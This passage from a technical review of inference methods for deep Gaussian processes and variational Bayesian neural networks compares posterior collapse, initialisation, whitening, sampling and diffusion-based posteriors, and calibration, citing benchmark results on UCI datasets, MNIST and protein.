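Duvenaud and colleagues suggested feeding the original inputs to every layer. Salimbeni and Deisenroth instead gave the inner layers a linear mean function, m(x) = xW. If a layer has as many outputs as inputs, W is the identity matrix and the mean copies the input. If it has fewer, W projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most. The Gaussian process models only deviations from this mean, so in one dimension each layer's slope is 1 plus a random term. If that term has a standard deviation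 of 0.1, the typical slope after ten layers is still 0.95.

The linear mean became the default in research and software, and researchers still attribute the degeneracy of deep Gaussian processes to repeated composition. Das, Ray and Bhattacharya (2026) do so in *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain*, where they propose a single Gaussian process that takes the layer number as an extra input.

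Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues doubt that flat priors are the reason the linear mean helps. Duvenaud and colleagues studied models with around 11 layers, while Salimbeni and Deisenroth used the linear mean even with two. Damianou and Lawrence also had success with five-layer models that used a zero mean, though their inference method was different.

### The starting point as the cause

DSVI users usually start every layer's variational mean m at zero and the inner layers' covariance S at a tiny value, such as 10⁻⁵ times the identity matrix. With a zero prior mean, an inner layer's mean output is then 0 for every input. The last layer effectively receives the dataset (0, y₁), (0, y₂), …, so the inputs cannot explain any of the variation in the outcomes. With a linear prior mean and the same starting values, the inner layer passes on a copy of x, and the last layer receives (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂),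 ….

To see what follows, Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues treat the last layer as a single Gaussian process with these fixed inputs. The best S, m and σ² then have exact formulas, which one can apply in turn. Suppose there are 100 data points, half with x = −1 and y = −1 and half with x = 1 and y = 1. The last layer has inducing points at −1 and 1, a kernel variance of 1 and a length scale of 0.3, and the noise variance starts at 0.5. One round of updates gives the following:

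| | Linear mean | Zero mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the last layer | −1 and 1 | 0 for every point |
| Variational means | −0.99 and 0.99 | 0 and 0 |
| Variational variances (prior: 1) | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Noise variance | 0.01 | 2.00 |

With the linear mean, the layer fits the data and the noise variance falls. With the zero mean, the update for m gives every outcome the same weight, and standardised outcomes sum to zero, so m stays at zero. The inducing points are also too far from 0 for the data to reduce their variance. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues found the same contrast using the same kind of updates on a toy dataset.

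In the full model, the first layer could escape by spreading its outputs apart. But the outcomes affect the first layer's gradient only through the slope of the last layer's mean, which is zero while m is zero. The first layer therefore gets no useful gradient until the last layer changes, and the last layer gets almost none until the first layer changes. With the linear mean, the last layer can start learning immediately.

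The initial predictive variance also matters. Both models start with a predictive mean of zero, but the zero-mean model has the same variance at every input. Raising σ² therefore reduces the penalty v/(2σ²) everywhere without increasing the KL term. With the linear mean, the variance is nearly zero close to the inducing points, so the model confidently predicts 0 there. If the outcome is 1.2, changing m improves the bound most. The same reasoning implies that collapse is more likely with few inducing points, a large initial S, a large kernel variance or a large initial noise variance. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues expect collapse to matter less for classifiers, which have no noise parameter that could account for the data.

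### Whitening

Most current software fits a transformed version of the inducing values. If K is their prior covariance, one writes K = LLᵀ, with L lower triangular, and sets u = Lv. The prior on v is N(0, I), so the inducing values are uncorrelated under the prior, and the optimiser adjusts a variational posterior N(m_v, S_v) over v. This is called whitening. In a zero-mean model it changes neither the prior nor the distributions that q can represent. The KL term becomes

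½ [trace(S_v) − log|S_v| − M + m_vᵀm_v],

which no longer depends on the kernel or on the positions of the inducing points.

Whitening makes optimisation easier. Suppose two inducing values each have a prior variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99. Without whitening, the KL term has a curvature of 0.5 in one direction of m and 100 in the other. A gradient step small enough to be stable in the steep direction makes very slow progress in the flat one. With whitening, both curvatures are 1.

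Collapse can happen with or without whitening, but without it the KL term fluctuates more during training, which can push the parameters into the collapsed state. One unwhitened form, available in GPyTorch and GPJax, also cancels part of the linear mean. In this form, m is the value of the function at the inducing points, so starting m at zero makes the layer's output zero at those points, whatever the prior mean. With many inducing points, the layer starts out almost as flat as one with a zero mean.

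### A better start for the zero-mean model

If the starting point is the problem, a zero-mean model should train well when initialized differently. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues initialize m in each inner layer so that the layer's mean output at its inducing inputs Z equals Z, which in whitened form means m_v = L⁻¹Z. The prior remains zero-mean, but each inner layer initially copies its input at the inducing points.

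A second version also sets the last layer's means to observed outcomes. This requires the inducing points to be training inputs, so the method picks inputs near the centres of clusters in the data. Because the initial fit depends strongly on the length scale, the method tries a range of length scales and keeps the one with the lowest error in ten-fold cross-validation on the training data.

Their first test was a one-dimensional function with several steps. They trained whitened models with two, three and five layers and 5, 20 and 100 inducing points, starting S at 10⁻⁵ in every layer. The ordinary zero-mean model collapsed at three and five layers with 5 inducing points, and at five layers with 20. With 100 it did not collapse, but the deeper fits were poor. When the last layer's S started at the prior covariance instead, four of the nine zero-mean models collapsed. The linear-mean models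 did not collapse in either setting.

They then compared the starting points using five layers and 100 inducing points:

| Model | RMSE, whitened | RMSE, unwhitened | Noise variance, whitened | Noise variance, unwhitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero mean, usual start | 0.459 | 0.990 | 0.110 | 0.121 |
| Linear mean | 0.032 | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| Zero mean, inner layers copy inputs | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
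| Zero mean, last layer also starts at outcomes | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.020 |

The unwhitened zero-mean model with the usual initialisation predicts no better than the average. Its noise variance of 0.121 is far below the value near 1 expected after a full collapse, perhaps because training used a very small learning rate and stopped while the noise was still rising. The last row has the lowest errors, but the whitened version ended with a KL term of about 316,000, compared with 259 for the linear mean. It is by far the worst fit in the table by the measure that training was meant to maximise.

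A ten-layer model with a linear mean and 20 inducing points nearly collapsed when the kernel variance started at 1, but fitted the data well when it started at 0.1. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues take this as evidence that noise in the optimisation, rather than a flat prior, causes the failure. However, a smaller kernel variance also keeps each layer's slope closer to 1, so the flat-prior explanation predicts the same improvement.

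The comparison of starting points is better evidence, because it leaves the zero-mean prior unchanged. They repeated it on eight UCI datasets with two to five layers, 100 inducing points and 20 random splits into training and test data. Collapse occurred only with the usual zero-mean start:

| Dataset | Layers | Whitened | Splits that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| yacht | 5 | yes | 7 of 20 |
| boston | 5 | no | 13 of 20 |
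| power | 5 | no | 6 of 20 |
| yacht | 4 | no | 20 of 20 |

Both proposed starts avoided collapse in these cases. On kin8nm, the whitened five-layer model with the usual start did not collapse either, but it had a smaller KL term and more noise than the model whose inner layers started as copies. Its test log-likelihood was about 1.35, compared with 1.38 for the other model, a small difference that was consistent across splits (p = 0.00005).

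In most other cases, the models' test log-likelihoods were similar. The whitened linear-mean model had the best average rank of the four across datasets, 2.07. The zero-mean models ranked 2.27 when the last layer also started at observed outcomes, 2.75 when only the inner layers started as copies, and 2.91 with the usual start. Results varied widely by dataset. The linear mean was worst on boston, while starting the last layer at observed outcomes was worst on power and energy. On energy, the search selected a length scale of about 6, which made the KL term very large.

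The starting point alone can therefore cause collapse in models of up to five layers, and a better starting point can prevent it. This does not contradict the result of Duvenaud and colleagues, which concerns the prior at greater depth. The linear mean's remaining advantage might come from the prior it defines, or from the new starting point matching that mean only at the inducing points.

### Pruned units in neural networks

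Bayesian neural networks can lose part of their capacity in a similar way. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) fitted a network with independent Gaussian weights and one hidden layer of 50 tanh units to the Boston housing data. In 39 of the units, the outgoing weight was confidently close to zero and all the incoming weights had returned to the prior, so these units contributed almost nothing to the predictions.

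The KL term can favor switching off a hidden unit. With 13 inputs and a bias, a unit has 14 incoming weights. Under a standard normal prior, giving its outgoing weight a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 adds 4.1 nats to the KL term, and the incoming weights can then stay at the prior and add nothing. Using the unit might require narrowing the 14 incoming weights to a standard deviation of 0.3, which adds 10.5 nats, plus more if their means shift. If both the incoming and outgoing weights stayed at the prior, they would add nothing to the KL term, but 39 such units would add a variance of about 30 to the predictions of an outcome with variance 1.

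When data are scarce, the exact posterior would be unsure about the outgoing weights rather than sure that they are zero. To rule out a poor model or poor initialization as the cause of lost units, Trippe and Turner generated data from a 50-unit network with weights drawn from the prior, and started the variational means at the true weights. The fit still lost many units, though fewer with 100 data points than with 5, and the fitted functions looked like a few steps.

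On boston, the log-likelihood of the training data improved and then worsened during training, which indicates underfitting. Trippe and Turner also compared three Gaussian families on six UCI datasets: one with fixed weight variances, one with learned variances, and one with correlations within each layer. The last family, the most flexible, was the worst on five of the datasets, but noisier gradients may have contributed because it could not use the local reparameterisation trick. The first two families differed most clearly on yacht, where fixed variances scored −0.70 and learned variances −1.00. The gaps on the other datasets were small, and learned variances did better on concrete.

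### Very wide networks return to the prior

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that the whole network can return to the prior as its layers widen. Their theorem applies to fully connected networks of any depth with independent Gaussian weights, a standard normal prior, outputs scaled by one over the square root of the width H, and Gaussian noise of fixed variance. The activation φ must have a bounded slope and be odd, meaning φ(−z) = −φ(z), as tanh is. As H grows with the dataset fixed, the predictions of the best variational posterior converge to those of the prior. The exact posterior instead converges to a Gaussian process posterior, which does fit the data.

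A linear network shows the reason. Let

f(x) = (w₁u₁ + … + w_H u_H) x / √H,

and suppose the data call for an average slope of 1. With independent weights, the average slope depends only on the products of the weights' means, which must add up to √H. The KL term is then at least √H, or 10 nats for a width of 100 and 1,000 nats for a width of a million. The benefit in the fit term does not grow with the width, so beyond some width the prior gives a better bound. If each pair wᵢ, uᵢ could have a correlation of 1/√H, the same average slope would cost only about half a nat at any width.

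The proof for tanh-like activations has the same structure. With one hidden layer and D inputs, the predicted mean at x differs from the prior mean by at most

(2/3) √((1 + ‖x‖²/D)/H) × KL.

The KL term of the best q cannot exceed its improvement in fit over the prior, and Coker and colleagues show that this improvement has an upper bound that does not depend on H. The difference in means therefore shrinks to zero as H grows, and they prove that the difference in variance does too. For Gaussian noise, the fit term depends only on the mean and variance, so the improvement in fit also shrinks to zero, and so does the KL term.

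These guarantees are loose. If the KL term were 50 nats, with one input at x = 1, the width would have to exceed about 222,000 for the formula to guarantee a mean within 0.1 of the prior's. With L hidden layers and N data points, the guarantee requires a width much larger than N^(L+1), which is a million for two layers and 100 points. In practice the effect appears at much smaller widths. In an experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, the predicted mean was within about 0.01 of zero for widths above 1,000. On real datasets such as concrete, the error of tanh networks rose with width.

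The theorem is also relevant to the dispute about depth. Foong and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues proved that well-behaved independent posteriors exist, but when the activations are odd and the network is wide enough, maximising the bound leads away from them. Coker and colleagues suggest that the common practice of lowering the weight of the KL term may partly undo this effect.

The result does not hold for every ReLU network. A ReLU unit has a positive average output under the prior, so moving each outgoing weight's mean by 1/√H changes the predicted mean by an amount that does not shrink to zero as the width H grows, while adding a total of half a nat to the KL divergence from the prior. Coker and colleagues used this to construct a dataset on which the best posterior does not return to the prior. On their other datasets, wider ReLU networks still fitted worse, but it was unclear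 whether the posteriors were approaching the prior. For classification with a logistic likelihood and an odd activation, Coker and colleagues proved that the mean and variance of the network's output return to their prior values, but only conjectured that the full distribution does.

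## What do more flexible posteriors add?

DSVI gives each layer's inducing values a Gaussian variational posterior, but the lower bound does not require this. Write U for the inducing values of all the layers and ℓ(U) for the average of log p(Y|Fᴸ) over the function values that are possible given U. The bound is then

E_q[ℓ(U)] − KL(q(U)‖p(U)),

and the best q of any shape is proportional to p(U) exp(ℓ(U)). With one layer and Gaussian noise, ℓ(U) is quadratic in U, so the best q is Gaussian and DSVI can find it. With two layers, the first layer's values enter the second layer's kernel, ℓ(U) is no longer quadratic, and a Gaussian can only approximate the best q.

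### Evidence that the posterior is not Gaussian

In *Inference in Deep Gaussian Processes using Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Havasi, Hernández-Lobato and Murillo-Fuentes (2018) fitted a two-layer model to a noiseless toy dataset with two separate best solutions. DSVI found one or the other, depending on its starting point, while a sampler found both.

Missing a peak matters for prediction only if the peaks give different predictions. If two peaks differ only by a sign flip in the weights that leaves the function unchanged, a q that covers one of them has a bound log 2 = 0.69 nats lower than a q that covers both, but its predictions are the same.

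Havasi and colleagues also drew posterior samples for real regression datasets. For each dataset, they picked 100 inducing values at random and tested whether the kurtosis of each, a measure of how heavy its tails are, matched that of a Gaussian. Every dataset had at least one p-value below 10⁻⁵, and some histograms had clearly separate peaks. The histograms are better evidence for several peaks than the kurtosis tests. Two equal, well-separated peaks have a kurtosis near 1, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, although Havasi and colleagues associate several peaks with high kurtosis. A high value points to heavy tails or a small second peak. The p-values are also probably too small, because the test assumes independent draws and successive samples from a Markov chain are correlated.

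### Sampling the inducing values

Havasi and colleagues used stochastic gradient HMC (SGHMC), a version of HMC that works with minibatches. It keeps a momentum r alongside the inducing values u and repeats two updates with a small step size ε:

change in u = εr,
change in r = −ε∇E(u) − εCr + Gaussian noise with variance 2ε(C − B).

Here E(u) is the negative log posterior density. Minibatch gradients are noisy, and the noise would keep adding energy to the moving particle if the friction C didn't remove it. B is an estimate of the noise already in the gradient, so the algorithm adds only the rest of the noise needed to balance the friction.

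The program estimates the gradient by drawing the layers' outputs given u and differentiating log p(y|F) + log p(u). This quantity averages to ℓ(u) + log p(u), so the chain's target is the best q described above, with no assumption about its shape.

The kernel parameters also need fitting. Adjusting them to the chain's current position fails because successive positions are so similar that the parameters overfit to them. Havasi and colleagues therefore keep a window of 300 recent samples. At every step they replace the oldest sample with a new one and update the parameters using one sample chosen at random from the window.

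Their largest reported gain was on 60,000 candidate molecules for solar cells, each described by 512 binary features. A five-layer model fitted with SGHMC had a test log-likelihood of −0.83, while the best DSVI model reached −1.25. On MNIST the difference was small, 98.0% accuracy against 97.8%. On the protein dataset, SGHMC finished 20,000 training steps 1.6 times faster than DSVI. It then ran for another 10,000 steps to collect its 200 samples, so the total time is about the same if those steps take as long as the training steps.

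Others have struggled to reproduce these gains. In *Deep Gaussian Processes with Importance-Weighted Variational Inference*, Salimbeni, Dutordoir and colleagues (2019) reran SGHMC on 41 datasets with standardised outcomes and 128 inducing points per layer. With two layers, the median change in log-likelihood relative to a single-layer Gaussian process was 0.06 for DSVI and −0.02 for SGHMC. With three layers, it was 0.09 for DSVI and −0.28 for SGHMC. On kin40k, naval and four other datasets, two-layer SGHMC scored between −1.41 and −1.43, which is what a model gets by always predicting the average.

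The posterior's shape cannot explain these failures, because SGHMC also did badly with a single layer, where the best q is Gaussian. On the houseelectric dataset it scored 0.01, against 1.37 for the variational fit. Salimbeni and colleagues list differences in batch size, starting values and learning rates among the likely causes, along with too short a chain. SGHMC can still be worth using, but its published scores depend heavily on tuning.

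### Do DSVI's predictions have several peaks?

A deep Gaussian process predicts a mixture of Gaussians, which can have several peaks. To check how far the predictions depart from a single Gaussian in practice, Salimbeni and colleagues computed their Shapiro–Wilk statistic at each test point. The statistic is 1 for a perfectly Gaussian sample and lower for other shapes. For two- and three-layer DSVI models, the median over test points was 1 to three decimal places on 40 of the 41 datasets. On the smallest dataset, which has 23 points, the medians were 0.89 and 0.77. Even with SGHMC, the median fell below 1 only on datasets of at most 517 points. DSVI's typical prediction is therefore close to a single Gaussian, although the median can miss unusual predictions at a minority of inputs.

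One reason is that the mixture comes entirely from uncertainty about the functions, which shrinks as data accumulate. In the earlier tanh(2g) example, the output had two peaks because g had a standard deviation of 1. With more data, the standard deviation might fall to 0.1. The function is almost straight over such a narrow range, so the output would be nearly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

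The other reason is the bound itself. Suppose a laboratory ran the chemist's assay in two ways without recording which, so that the same compound gives readings near −1 and near 1 equally often, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. For the mixture to have two peaks, half the sampled functions would have to pass through −1 and half through 1. The bound averages the log density over functions, and half of them would be 20 standard deviations from any given reading, so the fit term would be about −98.6 per reading. A single function at 0 with a noise standard deviation of 1 gives −1.42, so the bound strongly favours one wide Gaussian that peaks at 0, where no readings fall.

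### A random input for every data point

Salimbeni and colleagues change the model instead of the posterior. They give each data point its own random number w, drawn from N(0, 1), and feed it to the first layer as an additional input:

y = f(g([x, w])) + noise.

Each data point has its own random input w, so the same pair of functions can produce two different measurements at the same x. If f(g([x, w])) is −1 for negative w and 1 for positive w, the predictive distribution has two peaks, and more data won't remove them. Damianou and Lawrence's 2013 model also had a random variable for each data point, but added it to a layer's output. Using w as an input instead allows the shape and width of the predictive distribution to change with x.

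Each w needs a variational posterior q(w). Salimbeni and colleagues use a Gaussian whose mean and variance a small neural network computes from x and y. In the assay example, the exact posterior for a reading near 1 is the positive half of the normal curve. It gives a fit term of 1.38 and a KL term of 0.69, so the bound is 0.69, which equals the exact log density. A Gaussian q has to keep almost all of its mass above zero while staying close to the prior. The best one is roughly N(0.96, 0.08), with a bound of only 0.05.

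Importance weighting reduces this loss. The program draws K values of w from q and gives each one a weight, which is the data point's likelihood under that draw multiplied by p(w)/q(w). It then takes the logarithm of the average weight. With K = 1 this is the ordinary bound, and as K grows it remains a lower bound and approaches the exact average over w, 0.69 in the example.

Salimbeni and colleagues keep the closed-form average over the last layer by replacing the likelihood in each weight with the exponential of its expected logarithm. The K draws must share one draw of the earlier layer's function, which requires factorising a K × K matrix, an O(K³) operation. They used K = 5. The KL terms for the functions remain, so the bound cannot reach the log evidence even with unlimited draws.

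The table gives the median gain in test log-likelihood over a single-layer Gaussian process, across the 41 datasets.

| Gaussian process layers | No random input | Random input, ordinary bound | Random input, importance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Depth and the random input help on different datasets. On kin40k, three layers without a random input raised the score from 0.02 to 1.17, while one layer with a random input raised it only to 0.05. On the forest dataset, depth alone raised the score by only 0.01, but three layers with a random input raised it from −1.38 to −0.91. On protein, the importance-weighted two-layer model scored −0.61, compared with −0.98 for two-layer DSVI.

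Importance weighting sometimes prevented very poor scores. On the keggundirected dataset, a three-layer model with a random input scored −116 with the ordinary bound and 2.98 with importance weighting. The random input could also lower scores on small datasets, as on breast cancer (194 points), where the score fell from −1.34 to −1.80.

### When more draws weaken the training signal

Rudner, Key and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Signal-to-Noise Ratio Issues in Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* that, with importance weighting, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients for the parameters of q(w) falls as 1/√K. Going from 1 draw to 100 therefore cuts it to a tenth. As K grows, the average of the weights approaches the exact value whatever q is, so the bound depends less and less on these parameters. Their average gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/K, while its random error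 shrinks only as 1/√K. The gradients for the layers and kernels do not have this problem.

Their solution adapts the estimator from *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives*, which has the same average but much less noise. Its signal-to-noise ratio rises as √K, without extra computation.

They compared the two estimators on six datasets, using two-layer models, 50 draws and 20 random splits. Test log-likelihood rose on the two datasets where the shape of the distribution mattered most, from 0.59 to 0.63 on forest (p = 0.001) and from 2.33 to 2.57 on solar (p = 0.028). The differences on the other four were not significant. The problem was clear from about ten draws upwards, so it probably had little effect on the 2019 results, which used five.

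### Expectation propagation

Expectation propagation (EP) approximates the posterior by a product of simple terms, one per data point, and refits each term in turn while keeping the others fixed. Each refit matches a mean and a variance, which minimises a KL divergence in the opposite direction from variational inference. If the target has equal peaks at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 0.1, a Gaussian fitted by variational inference covers one peak, whereas a Gaussian fitted by EP has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.

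EP also scores each data point by the log of its average density rather than the average of its log density. In the assay example, the log of the average is 0.69 when half the functions pass through each reading, so EP does not favor the single wide Gaussian.

Hernández-Muñoz, Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Deep Gaussian Processes Using Expectation Propagation and Monte Carlo Methods*, combined EP with sampling and report accuracy comparable to or better than that of other leading methods. They also say that their predictions can have several peaks and input-dependent noise, and that other leading methods for deep Gaussian processes lack both properties. The claim about other methods agrees with the Shapiro–Wilk results for DSVI. It does not hold for the 2019 models with a random input, which have both properties, although those models add a variable that the plain deep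 Gaussian process lacks.

The two routes also classify the scatter differently. A random input is part of the model's noise, so its contribution counts as aleatoric. If EP represents the two assay readings by spreading the functions apart, the variance formula counts that spread as epistemic, even though more measurements of the same kind would not reduce it.

### Drawing inducing values with a neural network

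A more direct way to get a flexible q(U) is to train a neural network that turns random noise into inducing values. The KL term needs the density of q, but the network provides only samples. Implicit posterior variational inference (IPVI; Yu et al., 2019) therefore trains a second network to distinguish samples of q from samples of the prior. If the second network is perfect, its output equals log q(U)/p(U), and the objective is a true lower bound. Otherwise, it can underestimate the ratio and make the objective too high. In *Sparse Inducing Points in Deep Gaussian Processes*, Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2024) also criticise IPVI's training as unstable.

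Denoising diffusion variational inference (DDVI) borrows from image generators. A diffusion process adds noise to a sample in many small steps until almost nothing of the original is left. Running it backwards turns pure noise into a sample, but each backward step needs the gradient of the log density at that noise level, called the score. Image generators learn the score from example images, but DDVI has no examples to learn from because nobody can sample the posterior directly.

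DDVI gets around this with a reference process that has the same noise but starts from a simple Gaussian, so its score has a closed form. The objective, for a network s that stands in for the score, has these parts:

- the expected log-likelihood of the data, given the final inducing values;
- the log of the prior density of those values, minus their log density under the simple Gaussian;
- a penalty for every moment at which s differs from the reference score, weighted by the noise level;
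- a fixed KL divergence between the starting Gaussian and the reference process's own end distribution.

If s equals the reference score, the penalty is zero and the network has learned nothing from the data. The total is a lower bound on the log evidence because the term that Xu and colleagues leave out is a KL divergence between two processes, which cannot be negative. The program simulates the process in finite steps, so the bound holds only up to discretization error. The printed formula for the reference variance also omits a factor of 2 in its exponents. For a process whose variance should stay at 1, it gives 1.39 at time 1, so a program that used it would not compute a valid bound.

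One network can generate the inducing values of all the layers together, so DDVI can also represent dependence between layers.

DDVI always starts from the same Gaussian, which may be far from the posterior. Diffusion bridge variational inference (DBVI), introduced in *Diffusion Bridge Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), starts from a Gaussian with a learned mean. A small network computes that mean from the inducing inputs rather than from a minibatch, because the inducing inputs have the right dimensions and summarise the dataset, while a minibatch contains only part of it.

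Its objective is similar to DDVI's, and its inventors present it as a lower bound too, but the proof has a gap. The proof adds a term to the process's drift to account for conditioning on the starting point. The next step of a diffusion depends only on its present position, so conditioning on the starting point doesn't change the drift, although conditioning on a later position would. The objective may still work well in training, but a different argument is needed to show that it is a lower bound.

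### A flow without noise

*Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes* (May 2026) removes the noise from DBVI's process. Its method, OM-Path, draws a random starting point and moves it along a learned velocity field in ten steps. The loss is

−E[log p(y|F)] + ½ ∫ E‖v − v_ref‖² dt,

where v is the learned velocity and v_ref is the velocity that would reproduce the reference process's distributions without noise. The reference velocity has a closed form, so no network has to learn a score.

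The loss needs the squared penalty because the usual KL divergence between processes divides the squared difference in drift by the noise variance. The divergence therefore becomes infinite as the noise disappears, much as it did for dropout's point masses. The penalty stays finite, but, as the OM-Path paper states, the resulting loss is not a lower bound. It lacks the term for the density of q, which in a true bound favours a more spread-out q. Only the pull towards the reference velocity keeps the samples apart.

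They also built two versions with true lower bounds, which track how the density changes as the flow stretches or compresses space. Both did worse than OM-Path on every regression measure. The researchers attribute this to random estimates of the stretching, which make the gradients too noisy. That is plausible, but these two versions also have a different objective, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

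### Accuracy against cost

The same study tested six methods, each on a two-layer model with 128 inducing points per layer. The table gives the test NLL on standardised outcomes, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Points | DSVI | SGHMC | IPVI | DDVI | DBVI | OM-Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yacht | 308 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| boston | 506 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
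| energy | 768 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| qsar | 908 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| concrete | 1,030 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.23 | 1.03 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| power | 9,568 | 0.02 | – | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| protein | 45,730 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.11 |

Flexibility alone did not help. IPVI was worse than DSVI on all seven datasets, SGHMC beat DSVI only on boston, and DDVI beat it on three. DBVI beat DSVI on six datasets and OM-Path beat it on all seven, though by negligible margins on qsar and power.

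Paired tests then compared OM-Path with DBVI on ten matched random seeds, with slightly different averages from those in the table. On protein, OM-Path had a lower RMSE than DBVI (0.716 against 0.764) and a lower NLL (1.086 against 1.149; p = 0.002). The two tied on yacht and qsar, and OM-Path did worse on boston, energy and concrete, all small datasets. On power, OM-Path's NLL was 0.012 against 0.117 for DBVI (p = 0.014), but plain DSVI, which has a Gaussian posterior, scored 0.017. The gap therefore reflects bad runs of DBVI, and a Gaussian posterior was good enough on this dataset.

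Except with SGHMC, the extra computation is modest. OM-Path takes about 17% longer than DSVI on protein. In the DBVI paper's timings for three-layer models on MNIST, a training step took 0.34 seconds with DSVI, 0.38 with DDVI, 0.41 with DBVI and 1.14 with SGHMC. On CIFAR-10, a step took 8.04 seconds with SGHMC and 0.43 with DSVI. These timings contradict the speed advantage that Havasi and colleagues reported for SGHMC. Tuning is a larger burden. DDVI's inventors searched for a suitable network for each dataset, and in the 2026 comparison one of DDVI's ten runs on power stalled at the error of a constant prediction, even with a reduced learning rate.

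More flexible posteriors improve classification, but the size of the gain depends partly on the baseline. On MNIST, three-layer models reached 98.84% with DDVI and 99.02% with DBVI, against 97.17% for DSVI in the same table. Salimbeni and Deisenroth had reported 98.11% for three-layer DSVI in 2017, and against that figure DDVI's gain is less than half as large. DDVI and DBVI differ by 18 of the 10,000 test images, which is about the size of the sampling error. On HIGGS, the score of five-layer models rose from 0.846 with DSVI to 0.857 with DDVI and 0.859 with DBVI, still below the 0.885 that an ordinary neural network had reached.

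The protein result has a similar weakness. OM-Path's NLL of 1.086 is the best in its own study, but two-layer DSVI had an NLL of 0.98 in the 2019 experiments, also on standardised outcomes and with 128 inducing points. The 2019 models trained on 90% of the data for 100,000 steps with minibatches of 512, while the 2026 models trained on 80% of the data for 100 passes, or roughly 14,000 steps with minibatches of 256. Some of the flexible posteriors' gain may therefore come from faster progress on a short training schedule. Compared with DSVI in the same study, OM-Path lowered the protein NLL by about 0.15 nats, and the random input with importance weighting lowered it by 0.37.

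## Does maximising the lower bound lead to calibrated predictions?

Maximising the lower bound brings q as close to the posterior as its family allows. A chemist using the model cares whether the predictive distribution gives the right probability to affinities measured later. If the model is correct and q matches the posterior exactly, the two goals coincide, because no other forecast has a higher expected log-likelihood over the datasets that the prior can produce. With a restricted q or a wrong model, the goals can conflict, which is how Ober and Aitchison could get better bounds on small regression datasets without always getting better test log-likelihoods.

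### Where the function's variance counts

For a data point with noise variance σ² and a function value of mean μ and variance v, the bound's fit term is again

E_q[log p(y|f)] = log N(y; μ, σ²) − v/(2σ²),

while the test log-likelihood of the same prediction is

log E_q[p(y|f)] = log N(y; μ, σ² + v).

The charge for v has gone, and v widens the error bar instead. With σ² = 1 and an outcome 2 units from the predicted mean, the two expressions give:

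| Function variance v | Term in the bound | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.92 | −2.92 |
| 1 | −3.42 | −2.27 |
| 3 | −4.42 | −2.11 |
| 8 | −6.92 | −2.24 |

Raising v from 0 to 3 lowers the expected log-likelihood term in the bound by 1.5 but raises the test score by 0.81. The test score is highest when σ² + v equals the squared error, which is 4 here, whereas the expected log-likelihood term falls as v grows, whatever the error. Only the KL term can offset this fall, and it measures distance from the prior rather than the size of the model's errors.

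This matters most when errors are larger for some inputs than for others. Suppose the error variance is 0.1 for half the compounds and 1.9 for the other half, and the model has a single noise variance. Maximising the bound gives σ² near 1 and v near 0, for an average log-likelihood of −1.42. The 95% intervals then contain nearly every outcome in the first half but only 84% in the second. Setting σ² to 0.1, and v to 0 for the first half and 1.8 for the second, would raise the average log-likelihood to −1.00. But it would lower the fit term in the bound from −1.42 to −9.3, so maximising the bound would never give this solution.

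### Training the predictive density directly

The obvious remedy is to put the test score into the training objective. Jankowiak and others had done this for a single Gaussian process layer in a method called parametric predictive Gaussian process regression (PPGPR), which keeps the usual formulas for μ and v but maximises log N(y; μ, σ² + v) minus a multiple of the KL term. With two layers the predictive density is an average over the first layer's outputs, and the logarithm of a sampled average is biased. Jankowiak, Pleiss and Gardner (2020), in *Deep Sigma Point Processes*, avoid sampling by building a finite mixture:

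1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer output at x.
2. Form S inputs to the second layer, each equal to the mean plus ξₛ standard deviations.
3. Compute the second layer's mean and variance at each of these inputs.
4. Average the S Gaussians with weights ωₛ.

In the earlier two-layer example, the first layer's output at x = 1 had mean 0.61 and standard deviation 0.82. With ξ values of −√3, 0 and √3, the second layer would receive −0.81, 0.61 and 2.03. Weighting these values by 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 is a standard rule for approximating a Gaussian average. Jankowiak and colleagues found the rule too rigid and made the ξ's and ω's learnable. A full grid of points would also need 3⁵ = 243 components for a first layer with five outputs, so they move all the outputs together and use ten components whatever the width.

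The objective is the sum of the mixture's log densities at the training outcomes, minus β times the KL terms. Held-out data were used to choose β from values between 0.01 and 1.

Jankowiak and colleagues' main test used 12 regression datasets with roughly 10,000 to a million points each, standardised outcomes, and two-layer models with 300 inducing points per process. The table shows five of these datasets. The deep Gaussian process is a variational model of the DSVI type, and they tuned the weight of its KL term too.

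| Dataset | NLL, deep Gaussian process | NLL, PPGPR (one layer) | NLL, sigma points | RMSE, deep Gaussian process | RMSE, sigma points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kin40k | −1.10 | −1.28 | −2.02 | 0.088 | 0.048 |
| protein | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.607 | 0.596 |
| elevators | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.349 | 0.353 |
| keggundirected | −0.71 | −1.80 | −2.98 | 0.121 | 0.132 |
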